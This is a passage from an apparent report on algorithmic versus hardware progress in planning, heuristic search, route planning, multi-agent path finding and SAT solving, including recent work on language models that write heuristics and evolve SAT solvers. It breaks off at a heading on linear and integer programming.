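In 2011 the winner, a portfolio called Fast Downward Stone Soup, solved 185 of 280 instances. Merge-and-shrink solved 169, LM-cut 167, and the symbolic planner Gamer 148. In 2014, on harder instances, a symbolic planner came first. SymBA*-2 solved 53.9% of them, while a refined version of the 2011 portfolio solved 36.8%, merge-and-shrink 29.6% and LM-cut 26.8%. All of them ran on the same machines. SymBA*-2 solved 47% more instances than the refined portfolio and twice as many as LM-cut. That is a larger step than any in the Museum since FF, but two competitions are too few to show whether a step of that size is unusual.

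Vallati and colleagues attribute the gain to bidirectional search and to better ways of computing successor states and pruning the search. The comparison within a single planner family is less clear. The 2014 version of Gamer solved 32 more instances than the 2011 version, but 18 of those came from one domain in which the older version solved none. As in 2000, older methods still did better on some problems despite the large overall gain, and the old portfolio solved 18 instances that SymBA*-2 could not.

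Faster hardware had a modest effect here too. In the 2011 competition, which had a 30-minute limit, LM-cut and another planner, FD-Autotune, had solved 66% of their final totals after 30 seconds. Running 60 times as long raised their coverage by half, or about 7% per doubling of time. Gamer, by contrast, could spend the first 15 minutes building a table by searching backward from the goal, and then solved 59 instances in under three minutes. On a machine half as fast, with the same time limit and fixed schedule, it might have lost far more than 7% of its coverage.

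### Language models as planners and as authors of heuristics

Since 2025, researchers have used large language models to write heuristics. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had models write several candidate heuristics in Python for each domain, tested them on training problems and kept the best. An ordinary search then used the chosen heuristic, so any plan it returned was valid. These planners solved substantially more unseen problems than planners with leading general-purpose heuristics, even though the new heuristics ran in Python and the general-purpose ones in much faster, optimised C++. They were also competitive with the strongest method for learning a heuristic from examples.

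This looks like a large algorithmic gain, but the Museum makes a slightly different comparison. FF and LAMA start planning as soon as they receive an unfamiliar domain, while a heuristic written for one domain first requires model calls and training runs, which the time limit for each instance does not include. Whether the gain remains after counting this preparation depends on how many instances use the same heuristic. For a delivery company that solves the same type of problem every day, the preparation per problem would soon be negligible.

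Language models can also write the plan themselves. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, the same three researchers gave DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the PDDL files and asked for a complete plan. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced the meaningful names of objects and actions with arbitrary ones, which leaves the logic of the problem unchanged, but their performance fell less than that of earlier models. This is rapid progress in language models, but it does not count as algorithmic progress in planning, because the models use far more computing than LAMA. LAMA runs on one core of an ordinary processor, whereas a frontier model needs data-centre accelerators for every plan, in addition to the computing used to train it.

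## How much have better heuristics and preprocessing saved in puzzle and route search?

On the 15-puzzle, better heuristics cut the number of positions a program has to examine by a factor of about 11,000 and its running time by a factor of about 2,000. On road maps, preparing the network in advance made route queries about 20,000 times faster with almost no extra memory, and several million times faster with a great deal of it. Algorithmic progress is unusually easy to measure in these fields because a given search program examines the same positions on any machine, so published counts of positions can be compared without adjusting for the processor. These counts exclude the work done at each position and the work of building any tables beforehand.

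### Why a slightly better estimate saves so much

A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, always continues from the position with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the moves still needed. As in optimal planning, h must never overestimate. A* can need too much memory because it stores every position it generates, and the 15-puzzle (fifteen numbered tiles and a gap in a 4 × 4 frame) has about 10¹³ positions.

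Iterative-deepening A* (IDA*), which Richard Korf introduced in 1985, stores only the current line of moves. It starts with a limit equal to the estimate for the starting position and abandons a line once f, the moves made plus the estimate for the rest, exceeds the limit. With a limit of 40, for example, it drops a position reached after 20 moves if the estimate for the rest is 22. If no line succeeds, it raises the limit to the lowest f that exceeded it, here 42, and starts again. The repetition adds little work because each round is much larger than the last. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) reports that it adds only 8% on Rubik's Cube.

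Each position in the 15-puzzle leads on average to about 2.13 new ones, not counting the move that undoes the previous one. The number depends on where the gap is, and Edelkamp and Korf showed how to calculate the long-run average for such puzzles in *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces*. Without a heuristic, a search to depth d generates roughly 2.13^d positions. A heuristic that estimates h moves to the goal lets IDA* abandon paths about h moves earlier, so it generates roughly 2.13^(d − h). Raising the estimate by 8 moves therefore cuts the search by a factor of 2.13⁸, or about 424. Single-core performance improved by 52% a year in the late 1990s, and at that rate hardware would have needed about 14 years to produce the same speedup.

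### From Manhattan distance to pattern databases

The classic heuristic for the puzzle, Manhattan distance, adds up how many squares each tile is from its goal. It never overestimates the number of moves needed, because a move shifts one tile by one square, but it ignores how tiles block each other. The linear-conflict heuristic of 1992 adds two moves whenever two tiles are in their correct row but in the wrong order, since one must leave the row and come back.

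Pattern databases, which Culberson and Schaeffer introduced in 1996, replace such rules with a lookup table. The program picks a group of tiles, searches backwards from the solved puzzle and stores the number of moves needed from each arrangement of those tiles. The first tables also counted the moves of tiles outside the group, so a program with two tables could use only the larger value. In 2002 Korf and Felner removed this restriction in *Disjoint pattern database heuristics* by counting only moves of the group's own tiles. If one table covers seven tiles and another covers the remaining eight, no move is counted twice, so the program can add the two values.

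*Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2004) compared these heuristics on 1,000 random 15-puzzles, using IDA* on a 500 MHz PC. The puzzles' shortest solutions averaged 52.6 moves.

| Heuristic | Average estimate (moves) | Positions generated | Seconds | Memory for tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 36.9 | 401,189,630 | 53 | none |
| Linear conflict | 38.8 | 40,224,625 | 10 | none |
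| Additive tables, 5 + 5 + 5 tiles | 41.6 | 3,090,405 | 0.54 | 3 MB |
| Additive tables, 6 + 6 + 3 tiles | 42.9 | 617,555 | 0.16 | 34 MB |
| Additive tables, 7 + 8 tiles | 45.6 | 36,710 | 0.03 | 577 MB |

The largest tables raised the average estimate by 8.7 moves, which by the formula above should have reduced the search by a factor of about 700, but the actual factor was nearly 11,000. IDA* spends much of its time on positions with unusually low estimates, as Korf had noticed on Rubik's Cube, so a table that corrects the worst underestimates can save more than the rise in the average estimate suggests.

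Running time fell less than the number of positions because the program handled only 1.4 million positions a second with the largest tables, compared with 7.5 million with Manhattan distance. A more accurate heuristic can even increase total running time. Felner and his co-authors also tested a method that regroups the tiles at every position. When they added groups of four tiles to its groups of two and three, the number of positions fell from 707,476 to 110,394, but the average time rose from five seconds to nine.

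The 15-puzzle had a jump when progress is measured in running time, but not when it is measured in positions searched. Culberson and Schaeffer's first tables cut the positions searched by a factor of about 1,000 compared with Manhattan distance, but cut running time by a factor of only 12. In positions, the advances of 1992, 1996 and 2002 therefore gained factors of about 10, 100 and 11, and none comes near the threshold for a jump, which is three times the median gain in logarithms. In running time they gained factors of about 5, 2 and 170, and the additive tables of 2002 just pass the threshold of about 140. The evidence for both results is thin, because each rests on only three steps drawn from separate experiments.

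The total speedup of 2,000 between 1985 and 2002 amounts to about eleven doublings. Hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have doubled slightly more than eleven times in those 17 years, so methods and processors contributed about equally. The methods also relied on cheaper memory. Tables of 3 MB made the program about 100 times faster than it was with Manhattan distance, but the next factor of 20 took over 180 times as much memory. The simple layout for the largest tables did not fit in their machine, so Felner and his co-authors used a compact one that was slower to read. In *Compressing Pattern Databases*, Felner, Meshulam and colleagues later shrank the tables by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring entries, which cut search times by up to three orders of magnitude for a given amount of memory.

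The 5 × 5 version, the 24-puzzle, was impractical to solve with Manhattan distance, so no speedup can be calculated. Korf and Felner found shortest solutions to 50 random instances. In the later tests, ten instances took between 24 minutes and 44 days with 244 MB of tables. More memory would not have been enough without tables whose estimates could be added together. An older, non-additive table for just six tiles and the gap would have needed 2.4 billion entries, and its estimates would almost always have been lower than Manhattan distance.

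### Rubik's Cube and the price of memory

Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and each leads to about 13.3 new ones. Every twist moves eight pieces at once, so an estimate based on Manhattan distance has to be divided by the number of pieces a twist can help, and it averages only 5.5 moves. Korf calculated that a search to a depth of 18 moves with that estimate would take his workstation over 250 years. He built one table for the eight corner pieces and two for six edge pieces each, and used the largest of the three values as his estimate, which averaged 8.9 moves. A full search to 18 moves would then take less than four weeks. The speedup of at least 3,200 times equals about 19 years of hardware progress at 52% a year. The tables took an hour to build and 82 MB of memory. Korf used them to find what appear to be the first shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. He solved ten cubes,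 which needed 16 to 18 moves each and searches of between 3.7 billion and 1.02 trillion positions.

Memory limited the size of the tables. Tables for seven edge pieces would have taken 244 MB each instead of 20 MB. Storing them on disk would have slowed the program from 700,000 positions a second to 100, because each lookup would have taken ten milliseconds. Korf proposed that the number of positions searched is roughly the number of positions in the puzzle divided by the number of table entries, so doubling the memory would roughly halve the search.

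Grumser (2022), in *Engineering Optimal Solvers for Rubik's Cubes*, found that this rule still held with nearly a terabyte of tables. His program solved 5,000 random cubes in an average of 63 seconds each, using 18 threads. At the speed it ran, Korf's program would have taken an average of 5.8 days per cube on his ten cubes, so the gain over 25 years is about 8,000-fold. But Grumser's main table alone has 5,700 times as many entries as Korf's three together, and by Korf's rule that accounts for most of the difference. Grumser's own algorithmic addition, a way to skip positions the search has already reached by another route, saved about 10%. Correcting only for processor speed would therefore credit better algorithms with a gain that came mainly from larger memories. Rubik's Cube has too few separately measured advances to calculate a median, which is needed to count jumps.

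### Shortest paths on road networks

Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959, the standard method for finding a shortest route, searches outward from the start, always continuing from the nearest junction it has not yet processed. A* with straight-line distances barely improves on it when the goal is the quickest route, because the estimate of remaining travel time is far too low. It has to assume the highest speed anywhere on the map to guarantee that the search finds the quickest route. The large gains came from preprocessing, which analyzes the network once and stores information that speeds up all later queries.

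Contraction hierarchies, which date from 2008, rank junctions by importance and remove them one at a time, starting with the least important. Suppose a minor junction lies four minutes from junction A and six from junction B, and the only shortest route from A to B runs through it. The method replaces it with a ten-minute shortcut between A and B. A query searches from both ends at once and moves only to more important junctions, so it soon stops examining side streets.

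Hub labelling finds the shortest travel time between two junctions without a search. Each junction has a list of hubs and its distance to each one, chosen so that any two junctions share a hub on the shortest route between them. If the start is 10 minutes from hub X and 35 from hub Y, and the destination is 50 from X and 20 from Y, the trip takes 60 minutes through X and 55 through Y, so the answer is 55. The idea dates from 2003, but it became practical for road maps around 2011, when researchers built the lists from the junctions that a contraction-hierarchy query would visit.

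*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares the main methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The times are for one core of a 3.33 GHz processor, and the dates are from *Route Planning Algorithms* (Wagner, 2017).

| Method | Junctions examined | Query time | Preparation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 9,326,696 | 2.2 s | none | 0.4 GiB |
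| Dijkstra from both ends | 4,914,804 | 1.2 s | none | 0.4 GiB |
| Arc flags (2004) | 2,646 | 408 µs | 20 min | 0.6 GiB |
| Transit nodes (2007) | – | 2.09 µs | 22 min | 2.5 GiB |
| Contraction hierarchies (2008) | 280 | 110 µs | 5 min | 0.4 GiB |
| Hub labelling (2011) | – | 0.56 µs | 37 min | 18.8 GiB |
| Hub labelling, longest preparation | – | 0.25 µs | 60 h | 17.7 GiB |

Arc flags record, for each road, which regions of the map can be reached by a shortest route that starts with that road, so a query can ignore roads not flagged for its destination's region. Transit-node routing stores all distances between a small set of junctions that most long trips pass through.

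Contraction hierarchies save enough time over Dijkstra's algorithm to make up for their preparation time after about 140 queries. Hub labelling is another 200 times faster per query, but it uses 47 times as much memory and needs about 17 million queries to make up for its longer preparation. The 60-hour version would need roughly 700 billion queries to make up for its extra preparation. Preparation time matters even more when traffic changes the travel times. Customizable Route Planning, which takes 1.65 milliseconds per query on the same map, keeps the network's layout separate from the travel times so that it can incorporate new traffic data quickly.

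Hardware contributed very little by comparison. At Thompson's rate of 23% a year, single cores became about four times faster between 2004 and 2011. Bast and colleagues measured how fast different research groups' machines computed shortest paths, and the machine used in the original tests of contraction hierarchies was 2.7 times slower than their own. At 20% a year, hardware would take 54 years to match the speedup from contraction hierarchies and 83 years to match the speedup from hub labelling.

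Measured by query time, arc flags and transit nodes both count as jumps. The five successive records in the table cut query time by factors of 1.8, about 3,000, 195, 3.7 and 2.2, so a jump needs a factor of about 52. Of the two, only transit nodes needed much more memory. Contraction hierarchies set no speed record, but they needed only a sixth as much memory as transit nodes. The count of two jumps is uncertain, partly because the times come from later, more refined implementations. Earlier combinations of methods were also 10 to 100 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. If a gain of 100 counted as a separate step, neither arc flags nor transit nodes would pass the threshold.

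Query times on this task can no longer fall by a comparable factor. A single memory access took 0.06 microseconds on the test machine, so queries using the fastest hub labels already took only about four times as long as looking up the answer in a complete table, which would have filled more than a petabyte. Much of the newer work cited in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) concerns labelling methods for very large networks and for networks whose travel times change.

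### Many agents on one map

In multi-agent path finding, agents such as robots or game characters must cross a grid without colliding, and each move or wait counts as one step. Planning for the whole team at once is impractical because the number of joint positions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Conflict-based search, first published in 2012, plans each agent's path separately and then looks for a collision. If agents 1 and 2 would both enter a square at step 5, it creates two versions of the problem, one that bars agent 1 from the square at that step and one that bars agent 2. In each version, it replans only the barred agent's path. It always continues with the version that has the fewest total steps, so the first one it reaches without collisions is optimal. Researchers have since added better heuristics for choosing between versions and rules that resolve many equivalent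 collisions at once. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) cites a series of these refinements.

*Tracking Progress in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) tested six leading solvers, usually for one minute per instance. On a large video-game map, the four optimal solvers, most of them descended from conflict-based search, handled no more than 181 agents. LNS2, which repairs a quick first plan, handled up to four times as many. It failed on crowded instances because planning a single path around so many moving obstacles took several seconds instead of milliseconds. LaCAM, which lets agents follow their own shortest paths and push or swap places when they meet, solved instances reliably up to about 2,000 agents and some with around 5,000.

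LaCAM gives up the guarantee of an optimal solution, so its lead is not a speedup on the same task. In one set of instances on that map, its plans were up to about 40% worse than the theoretical minimum. The optimal solvers were much closer to one another in performance, and none did well on mazes. Sudden speedups are impossible to count here because most of the papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed compared a new solver with only one to three rivals on a small part of the benchmark. Their tracking site also leaves out running times, which are hard to compare across machines. Faster hardware would probably not have changed these results much. Shen and colleagues expect that even ten times as much running time would make little difference in many cases, and solvers based on conflict-based search may run out of memory first.

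## How often have SAT solvers jumped forward?

On the same type of machine, the best SAT solver from 2021 solves about six times as many modern instances as the best from 2002. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) established this by collecting and repairing old solvers, as the Planner Museum later did for planning. The largest gains came between 2001 and 2008, and SAT researchers disagree about whether any later gain was a breakthrough.

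### From backtracking to clause learning

A SAT formula usually takes the form of a list of clauses, and a solution has to meet at least one condition in every clause. Consider six variables (a, b, c, x, y and z) and five clauses:

1. a is false, or x is false, or y is true
2. a is false, or x is false, or y is false
3. a is false, or x is true, or z is true
4. a is false, or x is true, or z is false
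5. b is true, or c is true

Backtracking solvers, which follow a method that Davis, Logemann and Loveland published in 1962, guess one variable at a time. After each guess, they look for clauses with only one condition left that could still hold, and set its variable to make it hold, a step known as unit propagation. Suppose a solver takes the variables in alphabetical order and tries true first. It guesses that a, b, c and x are true. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 2. The solver changes x to false, clause 3 forces z to be true, and this violates clause 4. Neither conflict depends on b or c, but the solver goes back to c because that is the latest guess it has not yet reversed. It runs into the same two conflicts with c false and again with b false. It sets a to false and finds a solution only after six conflicts.

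GRASP, which Marques-Silva and Sakallah introduced in the mid-1990s, added clause learning, which traces each conflict back to the guesses that caused it. The first conflict in the example depends only on a and x, so the solver adds a new clause, "a is false, or x is false", and jumps straight back to a. The new clause forces x to be false, and clauses 3 and 4 conflict again. This second conflict depends only on a, so a must be false. The solver has found this after two conflicts instead of six. If the formula had ten pairs like b and c, plain backtracking would need 118,098 conflicts, while clause learning would still need only two.

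### From Chaff to Kissat

Chaff, released in 2001, made clause-learning solvers much faster. Unit propagation takes up most of a solver's running time, and Chaff reduced the work by watching only two conditions in each clause. As long as neither has failed, the clause cannot force a variable's value, so in a clause with 50 conditions the solver can ignore changes to the other 48. Chaff also chose the next variable more quickly than GRASP, which tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible and needed a lot of computing at every guess. Chaff gave each variable an activity score that rose when the variable appeared in a newly learned clause and then faded, which kept the search close to recent conflicts. BerkMin refined these scores, and MiniSat (2003) removed redundant conditions from learned clauses.

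SatELite, a preprocessor that won the 2005 competition in combination with MiniSat, simplifies the formula before the search starts. It eliminates a variable by combining the clauses that contain it. In the example, clauses 1 and 2 differ only in what they require of y, so together they mean that a is false or x is false. Clauses 3 and 4 likewise mean that a is false or x is true. Combining these two results eliminates x and shows, without guessing, that a is false. On larger formulas, elimination can create more clauses than it removes, so solvers limit its use.

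Learned clauses pile up and slow down propagation, so a solver has to delete most of them. Glucose, the winner in 2011 and 2012, scored each clause by the number of separate guesses behind its variables. The clause "a is false, or x is false" scores 2, because it depends on the guesses for a and x. Glucose kept clauses with low scores because they tend to become useful again. PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, had already introduced inprocessing, which alternates simplification with search, since facts learned during the search often allow further simplification. In 2016 MapleSAT began to alternate between a search mode that restarts often, which suits formulas without a solution, and one that restarts rarely, which suits formulas that have one.

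CaDiCaL (2019) and Kissat (2020) added local search and target phases. Local search gives every variable a value, then changes one value at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. It can find solutions quickly but cannot prove that none exists, so the solvers use its results as first guesses for the main search. With target phases, the solver also saves the largest set of values it has reached without a conflict and tries those values first.

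### Twenty-four solvers on six sets of instances

Biere and colleagues tested competition winners from 2002 to 2022 and a few earlier solvers, including GRASP and Boehm1, the winner of the first SAT competition in 1992. They used 2,000 instances from the competitions of 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2022. Every run used the same type of 2016 processor, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 127 GB of memory. Some solver authors had to search old computers for their code, and the repairs came to nearly 10,000 lines of code. The counts below are from a talk on the same work, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023).

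| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2019 set (400) | 2020 set (400) | 2021 set (400) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 17 | 24 | 57 | 14 |
| GRASP (1997) | 3 | 35 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 32 | 24 | 51 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 48 | 125 | 48 | 47 | 69 | 77 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | 64 | 156 | 135 | 83 | 118 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 178 | 112 | 184 | 190 |
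| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 187 | 140 | 184 | 191 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 74 | 203 | 187 | 162 | 196 | 205 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 74 | 217 | 217 | 179 | 228 | 237 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 80 | 235 | 234 | 206 | 244 | 245 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 76 | 229 | 231 | 228 | 256 | 266 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 258 | 248 | 276 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 80 | 245 | 251 | 271 | 284 | 284 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 256 | 277 | 290 | 281 |

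Clause learning alone helped little on these instances. GRASP has clause learning and Boehm1 does not, yet GRASP solved fewer instances on all four sets from 2019 onwards, probably because its slow rule for choosing variables outweighed the benefit. The large gain came with Chaff, which solved 47 instances from the 2022 set, compared with 7 for GRASP.

Biere and colleagues conclude that yearly progress has mostly been slow, with jumps arguably every three to five years, but they name only two. The first came with preprocessing, around 2006. The second appears in 2019 on the instances from 2021 and 2022, but in 2016 on older sets, with a minor improvement in 2020, so they call it inconsistent. They attribute this second jump to local search, more aggressive variable elimination and rephasing, which resets the values the solver tries first.

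Biere and colleagues give no numerical definition of a jump. Under the definition used here, the count depends on which steps are included in the median, as it did for planning. On the 2022 instances, the 24 solvers set 14 new records after Boehm1, with a median gain of 6%. Gains are compared in logarithms, so a jump must be at least three median gains compounded (1.06³), or 19%. Chaff (236%), BerkMin (57%), SatELite with MiniSat (92%) and the 2008 version of MiniSat (28%) qualify, but Kissat's 13% gain in 2020 does not. The 2011 instances give the same four jumps, plus GRASP. If every year from 2002 to 2022 counts as a step, including the eight without a new record, the median falls to 1.5% and seven years qualify as jumps, the last of them 2020. That is one jump every three years, close to Biere and colleagues' estimate, but it counts gains as small as 5%.

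Low starting totals inflate the early ratios, as they did for FF in planning. SatELite with MiniSat cut the number of unsolved 2022 instances by 22%, Kissat by 20% and Chaff by 9%. By this measure, the 2005 step to SatELite with MiniSat is the only jump, and Kissat narrowly misses the threshold.

Preprocessing may deserve less credit for the 2005 step than Biere and colleagues give it. MiniSat also entered that year's competition without the preprocessor SatELite. On the instances from 2022, MiniSat alone solved 135, compared with 148 for the combination and 77 for BerkMin, so most of the gain came from MiniSat's search. On the instances from 2020 and 2021, MiniSat solved more alone than with SatELite (88 against 83, and 141 against 118).

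Failures unrelated to search also lowered the totals of some old solvers. On the 2022 instances, the 2004 version of Chaff stopped without an answer before the time limit 85 times, and the 2003 solver Siege did so 102 times. Both were written for much smaller formulas and computers with much less memory. Biere and colleagues repaired several fixed size limits in the old solvers but left others, such as Boehm1's small default stack memory.

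### The acceleration of 2019 and 2020

The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, found a similar pattern in a separate test. Lars Kotthoff took the top, median and bottom solvers from each competition between 2016 and 2020 and ran all 15 on the 400 instances from the 2020 competition, using the same hardware. The best solvers barely changed from 2016 to 2018, then improved a lot in 2019 and again in 2020. The median solver of 2019 beat the winners of the three previous years, and the median solver of 2020 almost matched the 2019 winner. Rivals evidently adopted good ideas quickly, and it must have helped that SAT researchers commonly publish their code.

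Looking only at the winners makes the 2020 improvement seem more sudden than it was. Kissat, the 2020 winner, solved 31 more of the 2022 instances than MapleSAT, the 2019 winner. But the 2019 version of CaDiCaL, which did not win that year, already solved 21 more than MapleSAT.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Kotthoff calculated how much each solver added to the best performance achievable with the solvers available up to that year. Kissat added more than any other solver after 2016, which Kotthoff attributed almost entirely to more efficient data structures and algorithms. Biere and colleagues note that people usually credit local search and target phases. Neither study removed Kissat's features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. Kotthoff tentatively concluded that new techniques and better implementations had contributed equally over the whole period. Candy and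 smallsat, the solvers that added most in 2017 and 2019, relied on new heuristics, and neither won.

### Why one solver can look both stagnant and much faster

All three versions of Kissat solved 80 instances from 2002, but they solved 248, 271 and 277 from 2020. On the 2019 instances, the two later versions did slightly worse than the first. The 2002 set had few unsolved instances left, so a researcher with only that set would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

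The structure of the instances matters too. SBVA-CaDiCaL, the 2023 winner, adds new variables to make a formula shorter. Suppose a formula has 12 clauses of the form "a or b", one for each pairing of three conditions a with four conditions b. With an extra variable v, seven clauses are enough, three of the form "a or v" and four of the form "not v or b". This helps only if a formula contains such patterns. On the 2023 instances, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 285, while the previous year's winner solved 232. The original CaDiCaL, by then four years old, solved 256, more than any of the three versions of Kissat. On the 2022 instances, however, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 272, fewer than any of the Kissat versions.

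Biere and colleagues suspect that the entrants influenced this result, because teams submit some of the competition's instances. Several teams were working on similar techniques in 2023 and arguably submitted problems that suited those techniques. Under the SAT Competition's 2026 rules, each team should submit 20 new instances, at least ten of which should take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This keeps out trivial and hopelessly hard instances, but it also selects problems on which new solvers are likely to beat old ones.

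Laurent Simon, who co-wrote Glucose, had raised a similar objection to tests on recent instances and suggested that the 2011 set might show less progress. Biere and colleagues reply that it shows the same progress. This is true if progress is measured by the share of unsolved instances that became solvable. Between MiniSat in 2008 and Kissat-MAB-HyWalk in 2022, the number left unsolved fell by 52% on the 2011 set and by 57% on the 2020 set. But the number solved rose by only 29% on the 2011 set, compared with 147% on the 2020 set, mostly because MiniSat could already solve a larger share of the 2011 set.

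### Has there been a breakthrough since the early 2000s?

The Museum was partly a response to Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the creators of GRASP. Marques-Silva argued in 2019, and Sakallah in 2023, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in performance for close to two decades. Grace's survey reproduces running times collected by Marques-Silva that help explain this view. On one instance, Posit, a backtracking solver from 1994, took 311 seconds and GRASP took 0.02, a speedup of about 15,500. Chaff and MiniSat then solved other instances on which GRASP had run out of time after 1,800 seconds. On the three instances that took MiniSat longest, PicoSAT, from 2008, was only 1.4 to 2.5 times faster. Marques-Silva had chosen some of his instances to show how much solvers had improved, so the early speedups are not typical.

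The Museum refutes the claim if it means that solvers have barely improved, because the best solver now solves more than twice as many of the 2022 instances as the 2005 version of MiniSat. The claim is easier to defend if it means that nothing has matched the arrival of clause learning and Chaff. No record after 2005 beat the previous one by more than 28% on the 2022 instances, and the best solvers still use clause learning with the additions described above. The dispute is partly about whether many moderate gains amount to a breakthrough.

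The strongest evidence of stagnation comes from MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. MaxSAT programs usually call a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. According to Biere and colleagues, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared MiniSat with competition winners from 2016 to 2020 for this purpose, and found improvement on only two families of instances. Entrants tune their solvers for single, hard formulas, so time spent on simplification may help less when each call is short. MiniSat does worse on some other tasks that involve repeated calls. CaDiCaL beats it by a large margin at finding backbones, the variables that have the same value in every solution. Dutertre also found that solvers from 2019 were better than MiniSat on problems from hardware and software verification, although the solver that came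 second in the competition came only seventh on these problems.

Biere and colleagues acknowledge a stake in the result, since all of them have entered or helped organise the competition. Biere wrote or co-wrote several of the winning solvers. They also acknowledge that developers tune their solvers on past competition instances. The 2022 winner solved more instances than the 2021 winner on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 sets, which its developers could have used for tuning, but three fewer on the 2022 set. Tuning cannot explain all of its lead, though, because it solved nine more on the 2023 set, which did not exist when it was written. Tuning also cannot explain much of the progress since 2005, which is many times larger than these differences.

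### Running times from 2007 to 2011

Counts of solved instances don't measure speedup, but Grace had running times for the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions. Her summary gives an improvement of 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, but her detailed tables show faster progress. She compared the best times on 189 industrial and handmade instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions. Running times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, or 19% a year overall. For randomly generated problems, the overall rate was 12% a year on the easier part of each type and 29% on the harder part.

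A 19% cut in running time makes a solver 1.24 times as fast. By Thompson's figures, single-core speed grew 23% in those years, so methods and hardware contributed about equally. The 2011 competition used newer processors, with more memory but a lower clock rate, which may partly explain why solvers improved faster in the second period. Grace doubted that the new processors could explain all of the difference.

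The gains varied widely between instances. The ratio of new to old running time was spread almost evenly between zero and one. About 6% of the instances changed by less than 1%, and a few took two to ten times as long as before. Instances that had taken less than a second improved by 9% a year, and those that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24%. Grace left out instances that no solver had finished in one of the two years, so these averages exclude any that went from unsolved to solved.

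### Competitions since 2024

A new version of Kissat won all three categories of the main track in 2024. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, an announcement by Kissat's developers, describes the runners-up as "far behind". The 2025 result was much closer. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 instances, and two other versions of Kissat solved 321 and 317, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The competition ranks solvers by average running time, counting each unsolved instance as twice the time limit. On formulas that have a solution, AE-Kissat-MAB averaged 716 seconds, about half the runner-up's 1,397, although it solved only ten more of them. On formulas without a solution, it solved seven fewer than CaDiCaL, which won that category.

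The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that exploits symmetry. If a delivery problem has ten identical vans, swapping them can turn one solution into 3.6 million equivalent ones, and Satsuma adds clauses that rule out many of the duplicates. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a participating research group, gives the winner's total as 276. That total can't be compared directly with the earlier 327, because the instances and machines had changed. The 2025 organisers had already cut the memory from 128 GB to 30 GB, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* announced another new cluster and a set of 300 to 600 problems for 2026.

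The 2026 results also show that extra processor cores mainly deliver answers sooner and add little to the number of instances solved. SAtRes' own solver, Mallob, solved 300 instances in 1,000 seconds on 32 cores and 301 in 200 seconds on 800 cores. The 800-core runs had 32 times as much processor time as the single-core winner's 5,000 seconds, but solved only 9% more instances.

### Solvers evolved by language models

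Language models have begun to write and improve SAT solvers. *SolSearch* (2025) introduced a framework for generating solver code. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) went further with SATLUTION, a system that rewrites a complete solver over many cycles. It started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers and proofs and ran it on all of the competition's 400 instances, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

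After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's instances, which they had not used in developing them. Their best three solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The best solver's lead of 13 over the winner is a 4% gain, equal to 20% of the number of instances the winner left unsolved. The different hardware raised the winner's total by seven from its official competition result, about half the gain from the evolved code. SATLUTION did not take part in the competition. If the researchers chose their best three after seeing the 2025 results, the true lead may be somewhat smaller.

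Progress during the 70 cycles was gradual. Most of the easy gains came in the first five to ten, partly from combining the strengths of the original solvers, and improvement then slowed. SATLUTION needed about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances, even though it was using those instances for feedback. Eleven versions crashed on some instances, four gave invalid answers or proofs, and nine were much slower than their predecessors. The changes that were kept include better ways of choosing between heuristics, symmetry breaking and a more compact way of storing the watched conditions. Together they added more than 10,000 lines of code, and Yu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any single change.

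## How much faster have linear and integer programming solvers become?

Between about 2001 and 2020, better methods made linear programming (LP) solvers about nine times faster and mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers about 50 times faster, counting only problems that both the old and new solvers could solve. One clear candidate for a sudden speedup is version 6.5 of the solver CPLEX, which in 1998 was more than ten times as fast as the previous version.

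### Corners, branches and cuts

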